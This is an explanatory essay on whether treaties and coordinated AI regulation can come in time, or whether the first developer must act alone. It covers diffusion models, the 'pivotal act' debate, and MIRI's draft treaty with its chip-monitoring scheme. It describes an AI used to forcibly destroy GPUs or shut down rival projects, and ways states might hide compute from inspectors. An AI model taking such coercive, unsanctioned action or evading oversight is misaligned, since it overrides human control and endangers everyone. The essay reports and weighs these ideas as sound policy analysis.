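# Whether International Governance Is Too Slow to Replace Unilateral Action Against the Spread of Dangerous AI

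## The question and the terms needed to weigh it

Very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe if people used it to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon, or if its developers lost control of it. One careful developer cannot remove that danger, because another may build an unsafe system later. People who accept this disagree about how to stop other developers from building one. Some argue that the first capable developer or its government must act alone, because rivals will follow within months or a few years, and treaties, chip controls and coordinated regulation take longer than that. Others answer that governments can agree in time, or that national measures can hold off the danger while governments negotiate.

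### How a dangerous capability spreads

AI diffusion here means the spread of the ability to build dangerous AI from the first developer to others. (Economists also use "diffusion" for the everyday adoption of AI products.) The ability can spread when researchers publish their methods, engineers change employers, or chip makers sell the processors on which anyone with enough money can repeat the work. It also spreads as the work gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which better chips and algorithms cut the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. For example, a program that classifies images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some developers can skip most of the training. A company may release an open-weight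 model, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A spy or an insider may steal the parameters of a closed model. A rival may also train its own model on the output of a better one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found Chinese organisations doing this with American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

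Falling costs also help the leading company, because the same budget now buys a stronger model. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the performance effect. The leader can therefore stay ahead for years, even though each dangerous capability it discovers later reaches others. Its lead may help with defence, for example if its stronger model finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown are less hopeful about biology, because even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed.

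### The window and the follower gap

The window is the time between when the first developer reaches a dangerous capability and when others who might misuse it or lose control of it have it too. Pilz and colleagues call almost the same interval the "critical period" and argue that society's measures against the harm depend on how long it lasts.

The follower gap, a narrower measure, is the number of months a later developer needs to match the leader's capability. The window stays open after the gap has closed if the second developer is as careful as the first, and it may shut while every honest competitor is still far behind if somebody steals the leader's model. The gap also varies by skill. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public closed models on a general index, whereas Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7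 months behind on cyber* found about twice that for hacking and related skills. These comparisons count from public release, and a laboratory may have had the capability in private for some time before.

What the leader does next matters as well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, separates two quantities that people often run together. Calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time is the number of months for which the leader could halt and still remain ahead. In the model a follower advances partly through its own research, at speed *a*, and partly by absorbing what the leader has learned, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining capability gap *G* each month. As the gap narrows, less remains to absorb, and the follower has to cover the last stretch largely by its own research.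 If the speed of that research stays constant, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader had kept going, the follower would have made the same progress in roughly six months, because it would have had more to copy throughout. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not measure them. The mechanism still matters because it makes the length of the window depend partly on what the leader does.

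### Acting alone

Unilateral action is a step that one company or state takes without the consent of those it affects. It ranges from a licensing rule for chips to an air raid.

The extreme case is the pivotal act, an action that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI and is usually imagined as done with a powerful AI. In the standard example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, an AI under its makers' control melts all the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI. This is a toy example. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an August 2023 essay, adds that the AI might have to keep destroying suitable hardware indefinitely because factories could make more.

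The phrase "pivotal act" has an older and stricter sense. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Such an act need not coerce anybody. Making some humans far more intelligent than any now alive could qualify, but curing cancer would not, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Delaying advanced AI by a few years or decades does not qualify either, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to using the phrase that way. Arguments about governance, however, are nearly always about the coercive version. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes such plans, describes it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* as a company's intention to "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly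 human breadth of ability.

A state can also attack a rival's project by ordinary means, such as corrupting its software, cutting its power or bombing its data centre. Sabotage and bombing have both been used against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Unlike the pivotal act in its usual form, such an attack needs no advanced AI. It damages particular buildings and machines but leaves the published methods and most of the expertise intact.

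One-sided restrictions can slow AI development without destroying anything. A government can forbid its firms to sell advanced chips to a rival, or a company can withhold a model or pause its own research. Export controls slow the developers trying to catch up with the leader. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, groups them with transparency laws as policies that "preserve optionality", meaning that they leave room for a faster response later, but he calls the whole set insufficient. A company's own pause slows the leader, and it gains time only while nobody else supplies what the company holds back. When the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights in January 2025, it put capable models of that type outside any American laboratory's control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes that the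 release shortened whatever advantage one-sided American withholding could have brought. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months loses its place to the follower.

### Acting together

International governance includes treaties, agreements among supplier states, and regulation coordinated between countries. These differ in who must agree and how formal the agreement must be.

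A treaty binds the states that join it once it enters into force, normally some time after signature because national legislatures or governments must ratify it first. Gan cites the American and Soviet limits on strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris Agreement on climate as treaties between rivals or among nearly all countries, and observes that each relied on terms the parties could check. Plan A, a scenario also by the AI Futures Project, illustrates what such terms might be for AI. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at essentially all mental tasks), pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, and inspectors count chips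 and audit data centres. A simpler treaty might set a training threshold, the number of calculations (FLOP) a developer may use to train one model before a rule applies.

In a supplier group, states that sell a sensitive technology agree on common export limits, usually without a treaty. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do this for reactors, fuel and related equipment. Such a group can in principle form faster than a treaty because few governments have to consent and none has to ratify anything. But buyers are not part of the group, and to them its rules look much like unilateral action by several states at once.

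Under coordinated regulation, each country passes a matching law. Amodei's proposal for the United States could serve as a template. It would require qualified outsiders to test any model above a compute threshold for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and it would let the government block a model that failed. Such a law binds developers only where it applies, and it becomes international governance when other countries with capable developers adopt and enforce an equivalent.

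The line between unilateral action and international governance is sometimes blurred. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* treats a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and illegal way of imposing regulation, and suggests that states might one day use AI to enforce lawful regulation, which would look rather similar. An export control can begin as one country's decision and later become a supplier group's common rule. Whether the affected states consented is a more useful test than which tool was used. A ban on large training runs is governance if the affected states accepted it and unilateral action if one of them imposed it.

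### The comparison of times

Whether governance is too slow comes down to an inequality. It arrives in time only if

time to gain political will + negotiation + entry into force + building verification < the window

The left-hand side is a formation time, the time a regime takes to come into being. The figure means little without a stated start and end, because the choice of start can often make a treaty look quick or slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature in July 1968, but more than eight years after the December 1961 United Nations resolution that called for such an agreement.

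Securing political will has been the hardest stage so far. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw little reason to, since the AI they saw looked like an ordinary consumer product. He thinks that changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack alarmed governments. A trigger event is a crisis, accident or discovery like this one that makes governments willing to act. It can greatly shorten the first stage, but it may come only when a developer already has the dangerous capability and the window has begun.

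Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, adds a second deadline after the first. Gan argues that detecting a secret advance and responding to it must together take less time than the cheater needs to catch up. In his scenario, that catch-up time falls during a pause from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, because both sides keep installing chips. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a breach could be fast enough on the first day of the pause but would be too slow a year later. An agreement that meets the first deadline can therefore still fail if its inspectorate was designed for the conditions at the start.

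Adding up the four stages would often overstate the delay, because they can overlap. Engineers can develop ways of counting chips while diplomats negotiate, and inspectors can train while legislatures ratify. Governments may also start before the window opens. If they start two years before any developer has the dangerous capability, they have those two years in addition to the window, provided they can find the political will to act on a forecast.

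Partial measures can also change the right-hand side, and may lengthen the window enough for slower measures to arrive. Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the speed of the follower's own research, as chip controls might, raises the catch-up time to a little over 16 months. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's knowledge, for instance through better security, has almost the same effect. The extra four months could matter to a supplier group that is nearly ready, though they would not be enough for a treaty that needs five years.

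Unilateral action needs a similar calculation because it also takes time to prepare. A company planning a pivotal act has to build an AI capable of carrying it out, and establish that the AI will do what its makers intend, before the nearest rival catches up. A state planning sabotage has to find the right facilities, get access to them and prepare for retaliation. Even an export control requires officials to draft a rule and process licences, and some cooperation from any other countries that make the same goods. The relevant period ends when rivals lose the ability to proceed, which may be long after someone gives the order.

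## The case that only unilateral action can come in time

The best-known statement of this case is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Most concern alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend. A handful near the start concern other developers, and from these he concludes that the first group able to build such an AI must stop the rest. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that later endorsed an international treaty.

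### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky first argues that the ability to destroy the world with AI will spread, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer gains this ability, five others will have it too. Weaker developers will follow, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power. He does not derive the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the list he writes of six months, one year or three years. The exact number does not matter to the argument as long as the interval is shorter than the time governments need to act.

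In his view, even if all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone outside the agreement could build dangerous AI with modest means. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

Once dangerous AI has spread, one careless developer is enough to cause serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five followers has a one-in-five chance of losing control of its system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten followers, it is 89 per cent. The leader's own care does not change these figures. The risk would be lower if the followers copied the leader's safety methods, or if their techniques were similar enough to tend to succeed or fail together.

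For this reason Yudkowsky does not count building a weak, harmless system as a success. He compares it to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, openly disdained talk of AI safety. On this view, if governments will not stop the laboratories that follow, the leading one must do so while the number of developers with an AI that could destroy the world is still "few or one".

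The act must also be powerful. "There are no pivotal weak acts," Yudkowsky writes. If people could stop every AI project by means they understand, they would not need to wait for AI to do it. Since they cannot, they would have to rely on a system that can do what they cannot, against opponents roughly as capable as themselves. Limits on its abilities would not be enough to make such a system safe. He gives the example of a language model that posts well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but would not stop the next laboratory.

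### Why "burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky uses the example of an AI that destroys every GPU in the world to show how much power a pivotal act requires. He does not advocate it, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of what a developer would have to do. Microscopic machines would need to find chips all over the world, and having to work in such an open and complicated environment would make the AI needlessly hard to align. A real plan would presumably involve something a little easier. He does not name one because every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss in public, and he wanted an example that he could truthfully say he did not advocate.

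He also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking whether each would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He argues that many clever-sounding proposals fail because the resulting system either could not do anything that powerful or would not be easy to align.

In a later exchange with Critch, Yudkowsky said he had chosen a frightening example to be frank, since a vague plan sounds gentler than it is. Critch had suggested a worldwide network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that would disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. The question about countries that refuse also applies to treaties, because an agreement meant to stop everyone has to deal with the states that stay out.

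Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, prefers a less destructive example. The leader would use its AI to create fast-running computer copies of human brains. Thousands of copies of its best thinkers would then watch the world's AI projects and step in only where danger arose. This would spare most of the world's hardware, but the AI would have to solve one of the hardest problems in neuroscience before any follower caught up.

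### A small group with great power

Any group that could do such things would hold extraordinary power over everyone else. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, addressed this worry in October 2022. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but sees none, and he doubts that a committee would design one well. He therefore thinks the task falls to whoever is capable of it when the danger arrives. In his view, that group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress, rather than impose its own values on the future. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any group alive today to make its morals permanent, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so.

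Soares expects that people able to solve alignment would also be willing to give up the power it brought them, because both require unusual competence and good sense. This is a guess about their character, and no group has ever held this kind of power. By then, the alignment researchers he has in mind may also have little say over the company that employs them, or over a government that takes over the project.

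In a reply to the essay, which he had helped edit, Bensinger noted that less than a year separated Go programs that could not beat any professional from programs that no human could beat. He expected a similarly short interval, perhaps one year or five, between the first AI to match top scientists at open-ended reasoning about the physical world and the point when humans could no longer keep up. He argued that most hopes for governance depend on having closer to fifty years, in which people would experiment with human-level AI, live through accidents, watch the first laws fail, correct them, and slowly build agreement among researchers and then governments.

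Bensinger's one to five years was an estimate of how long AI would take to climb from the level of the best scientists to far above it, while Yudkowsky's two years was an estimate of how far behind the followers would be. A fast climb could present governments with a dangerous system before they had agreed on anything, even if no second developer was close. The fifty-year figure applies to one demanding kind of governance, in which institutions learn by trial and error. Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher to whom Bensinger was replying, objected that two rival states can agree on narrower limits in less than five years.

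### COVID-19 and the regulators

The argument still needs a reason to think governments will fail. Much of the evidence in the 2022 debate came from pandemics, a familiar danger that the authorities had long planned for.

Bensinger used COVID-19 testing as an example. In the first weeks of the outbreak, the US Food and Drug Administration kept laboratories from using tests it had not authorised. The rule reduced the potential harm from faulty tests, but the resulting shortage of tests did much more harm. He concluded that a cautious procedure can make each step safer but the outcome worse, and that extra hurdles for the most careful AI developer could have the same effect.

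This failure is weak evidence that governments cannot stop a dangerous technology, because the regulator was able to impose an immediate nationwide ban, even though it banned the wrong thing. The same governments also paid for vaccines and authorised them within a year of the outbreak, much faster than usual. Agreement between countries took longer. The member states of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025, long after the emergency had ended.

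### The gain-of-function challenge

Critch had argued that a company could demonstrate alarming AI capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation. In an April 2022 comment under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth based his objection on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other biological agents new properties and sometimes makes them more contagious or deadly. He wrote that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating this research, and plenty of frightening demonstrations, but had still not banned it. He therefore doubted that governments would jointly stop AI, which he thought was the harder case because its central problems are more difficult to notice than a plague and because people could make fortunes from it, unlike from dangerous viruses. Another participant in the discussion cited the same example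 to explain Yudkowsky's pessimism about collective action.

The United States has acted since then. The White House's executive order of 5 May, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required officials to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it at home until they had written a new policy. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

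The permanent rule took much longer. The order allowed 120 days, which ran out in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025), an American magazine, that he saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order and over four years after Wentworth's comment. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of work that could seriously harm society and that produces, or is likely to produce, any of seven results. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

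The policy is a ban on federal funding. Only a new statute could stop all such work by American organisations, according to a footnote in the policy. The order called for a strategy on privately funded research by the start of November 2025, but the policy of July 2026 still left the matter for a working group to explore. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though refusing may cost them federal funding later. Scientists may still use federal money to design new agents purely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy only encourages other countries to stop.

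Even the federal part was slow to take effect. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November 2026 as the implementation date, and the policy gives research institutions until January 2027 to set up their review bodies. In the meantime, under the suspension, projects that the NIH had already flagged stay paused until the agency issues its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

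A later president could also undo the policy without asking Congress. The May 2025 order displaced a Biden administration oversight policy one day before that policy was due to take effect. An earlier pause on funding for some of these experiments lasted from 2014 to 2017.

Part of the difficulty is that dangerous and useful research overlap. The American Society for Microbiology objected, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would hamper the country's response to outbreaks. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had likewise warned that the 2025 order endangered research that protects people from disease. A government that wanted to ban dangerous AI would face the same dispute over what to prohibit, with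 far more money at stake.

These events refute the blunt version of the challenge, that governments will do nothing about research of this kind. They also show that a government can cut off research it funds within days. But Wentworth's point about an international ban still mostly holds, because only one country has acted, and its decision about its own budget binds nobody else. Funding cuts would also work poorly against AI, because companies pay for nearly all of the most advanced work.

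A single example is limited evidence, especially one that Wentworth picked because it was a failure. Governments have jointly banned other dangerous things, and a ban on AI should be easier to enforce in at least one respect, because training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than a small virology laboratory.

In a later review, printed with *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose "at least some Bayes points", meaning credit as a forecaster, because the world had moved marginally closer over the previous year to governments stopping work on AI capabilities. He still saw no ban and did not expect one. The review predates the American order on gain-of-function research, so the order did not influence his change of mind.

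### How much likelier is success alone?

In the same discussion, Wentworth made a stronger claim in reply to Critch's objection that nobody can prepare for a unilateral act without frightening other laboratories and institutions. He argued that Critch had listed the troubles of planning such an act but also needed to compare it with the alternative, an act that the major governments carry out together. Wentworth judged that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying one out by multiple orders of magnitude, even after accounting for how others would react to the intention.

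Wentworth was right to ask for a comparison, since Critch's post does not make one. But he gave no calculation to support his own very strong answer. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, so even if the unilateral route were certain to work, the joint route could have at most a 1 per cent chance. If the unilateral route has a 10 per cent chance, the joint route can have at most 0.1 per cent. Anyone who gives governments even a 2 per cent chance of acting together in time must reject the claim, whatever they think of the leader's prospects.

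A slow and incomplete restriction on gain-of-function research gives reason to be pessimistic about governments, but it cannot by itself show that their chance of success is below 1 per cent.

Wentworth compares the chances that each route ends in a completed act, but his measure also omits the harm from failed attempts, which may be much greater on one route than on the other. When treaty talks collapse, the world is roughly where it was before, apart from the lost time. A company that loses control of the AI it built for a pivotal act may cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.

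### From slow governance to unilateral action

Even if governments are too slow to prevent the catastrophe, it does not follow that a company or a single state can prevent it. Bensinger warned his own side about this. He wrote that the leading developers should above all not destroy the world themselves, and should not argue that because something must be done, any available action will do.

A little algebra shows where the gap lies. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and *g* the chance that governance prevents it in time. Without a unilateral act, the risk is

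*q* = (1 − *g*) *c*

Let *r* be the chance that the attempt at a pivotal act ends in catastrophe, and assume, generously, that it otherwise removes the danger for good. The attempt then reduces the overall risk only if *r* is smaller than *q*. Evidence that governments are slow lowers *g* and so raises *q*, but it leaves *r* unknown. If *c* is 90 per cent, for instance, and *g* falls from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, *q* rises from 63 to 89 per cent. That would be enough to justify an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of disaster, but not one with a 95 per cent chance.

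*AGI Ruin* itself gives reasons to think that *r* is very high. Yudkowsky compares an AI in the middle of a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. Its makers would have to trust it in conditions where a mistake would be fatal, after training it only in conditions where mistakes are survivable. They also could not rehearse the act, he observes, because other people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs. He believes that researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to solve it under the conditions they face.

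He therefore argues that if the leader can align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, it should use it, but he doubts that the leader can. He would accept an AI that could carry out the act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is the near-certain death of everyone. A reader who puts the danger from followers at 10 per cent would have to refuse the same gamble.

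The short window also creates a problem for the leader, because rushing to make its own system trustworthy raises *r*. A state that relies on export controls or sabotage avoids this problem, because people carry out these measures with tools they already understand. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, however, such measures are too weak to be decisive.

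## The case that a treaty can be made in time

Critch accepts most of the reasoning behind the pivotal act, including the danger from developers who follow the first careful one. But he would change the usual argument's phrase "the group allows" to "the world allows", because the developer that first sees the danger does not have to be the one that stops it.

Critch's alternative, in which a company shows alarming capabilities to outsiders who then help to regulate them, also starts earlier. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably build other systems with abilities that people had thought impossible or harmless, so the search for political will begins before the window opens. Critch does not rule out force, as his idea of electromagnetic-pulse emitters showed, but he thinks companies developing AGI should not be the ones planning to build such devices. He later described a "pivotal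 process", in which many institutions together end the danger without any one of them taking decisive action. He did not promise that they would solve the coordination problems this involves.

Events in 2026 partly tested his idea. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from wide release because of its skill at cyberattack. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) recounts that by late June the US government had set up voluntary reviews of models before release and used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models. The demonstration had therefore led a government to act within three months. But both measures were purely American, and neither limited what a developer may train.

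Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, went further than Critch. His reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls the whole idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, developers with aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller steps, none of which would have to be decisive. They could use it to speed up alignment research, to demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and to take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

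Christiano also doubts that a company could use overwhelming power for one limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate terms to everyone, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about how governments work, which Christiano does not think Yudkowsky has earned.

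Christiano concedes that stopping the development of powerful AI would take a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity rises to such challenges. He still puts the chance of a successful policy well above the overall odds Yudkowsky gives for humanity's survival, though he gives no figure and says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. A treaty can be the better option even if governments are bad at coordinating. For example, someone who gives a developer a 2 per cent chance of aligning an AI strong enough for a pivotal act should prefer a treaty that has a 5 per cent chance of working.

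### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed the idea of the pivotal act, eventually reached a similar conclusion. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI had put much more hope in a solution to AI diffusion that relied on aligned AI than in a worldwide halt, because a halt had seemed so obviously difficult to agree on and enforce.

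MIRI then became less hopeful about a technical solution. Soares had already written in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week his article drew more traffic than any other page on the magazine's site. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the leader of the US Senate opened a forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

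Bourgon still thought political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. Building one would require much less political will at the start than a moratorium.

MIRI's staff came to favor a treaty because they had become more pessimistic about the alternative and thought they had some time, not because they had found that treaties are quick. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

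### The draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, whose decisions must be unanimous. Other countries would join later, either for security and access to computing or under pressure from sanctions. Few governments would therefore have to approve the first version of the agreement or a change to it. A technical body would run inspections and keep the limits up to date, and its director could change a key limit in an emergency for up to 30 days without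 the council's approval, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

The central rule sets two thresholds for training. States would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would see the code and data and could pause the run. Further training of an existing model, which can add abilities with little compute, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

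Limits on training are hard to enforce if inspectors cannot find the chips. The proposed treaty would require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many. The proposed timetable starts with the largest clusters.

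| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls shortly before an unregistered cluster could finish a forbidden run. At the largest size, the run would take only hours and could finish before the deadline. But an owner could hardly hide 100,000 chips, and governments should know where such sites are before the treaty begins.

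The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If this continued, inspectors would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate to hold ability constant, and a limit of 16 chips would drop below a single chip within three years. Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

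The states would therefore ban or supervise work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread over many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable. Medical and other narrow applications could continue. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so interviews and whistleblowers could cover much of the field. But a new algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre, so this part of the agreement would be harder to check than the limits on hardware.

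Enforcement would start with diplomacy. A state accused of a breach would have five days to answer, and the council could then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence, including one in a country that never joined. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. Because the council acts by unanimity, it presumably could not condemn the United States or China without that state's own vote.

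If consent is the test, a strike on a country outside the agreement is unilateral, because that country never agreed to it. The agreement differs from a pivotal act because governments would settle the grounds for force beforehand, in public, and use weapons they already have, though a country that refuses to join might see little difference.

### The order of the steps

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches a hypothetical route in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Each country also starts to track its chips, and research on verification begins. In the second stage, the countries open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and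 announce large training runs in advance. They wait until the third stage to negotiate binding limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement follows in the fourth. The last two stages concern how to use the time gained and how to eventually build superintelligence safely.

A government could take the early steps with modest political support, and some of the work would overlap. But the appendix gives no dates for its stages, so it cannot show that the full agreement would be in place before the danger arrives.

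The draft treaty also has an earlier deadline than a pivotal act, which has to come before the window closes. The treaty should be in force before the window opens, because its limits apply to training. Once somebody has trained a catastrophic system, others might run a copy on chips the treaty lets them keep using, and inspectors would have to police the running of models too. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive controls. They also worry that delay will spread more chips around the world and give states time to build secret facilities.

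A halt by the United States alone would not solve this problem. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years.

### What inspectors need first

Before anyone can check compliance, governments must know where the chips are. Much of this work needs no new technology. Companies can declare their clusters, and officials can compare the declarations with sales records from Nvidia, other chip makers and the firms that build servers. Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, their electrical substations and the heat they give off. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site, where racks and cooling equipment would quickly reveal a data centre. Former employees and technicians can report what is missing from the records.

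Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same case by pointing to the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. He also cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

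These methods work best on large sites. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 16 American homes, too little for satellites or power companies to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could reach the training limit in three hours. Monitoring the factories from now on would not find any of these chips, and an offer to buy or store them would attract mainly owners with nothing to hide. The plan therefore includes informers, sting operations and a two-year search for the smallest clusters.

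Inspectors who find a chip still have to determine whether its owner is using it for training or for inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that separating harmless from dangerous uses is difficult. The draft would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the facilities. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because large training runs depend on fast ones, and close any facility whose work they cannot verify. These measures are crude and intrusive, and companies would probably lose some harmless business, but governments could start them with existing equipment.

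Devices built into the chips would allow freer use of them with fewer inspection visits. They could report a chip's location and what kind of work it was doing, or stop it unless several governments renewed its licence. The engineering is still at an early stage. Existing chips lack the necessary firmware, owners could decline to install it, and a determined state could probably defeat the security of current hardware. New chips could have better protection from the start, but they would take years to replace the old ones.

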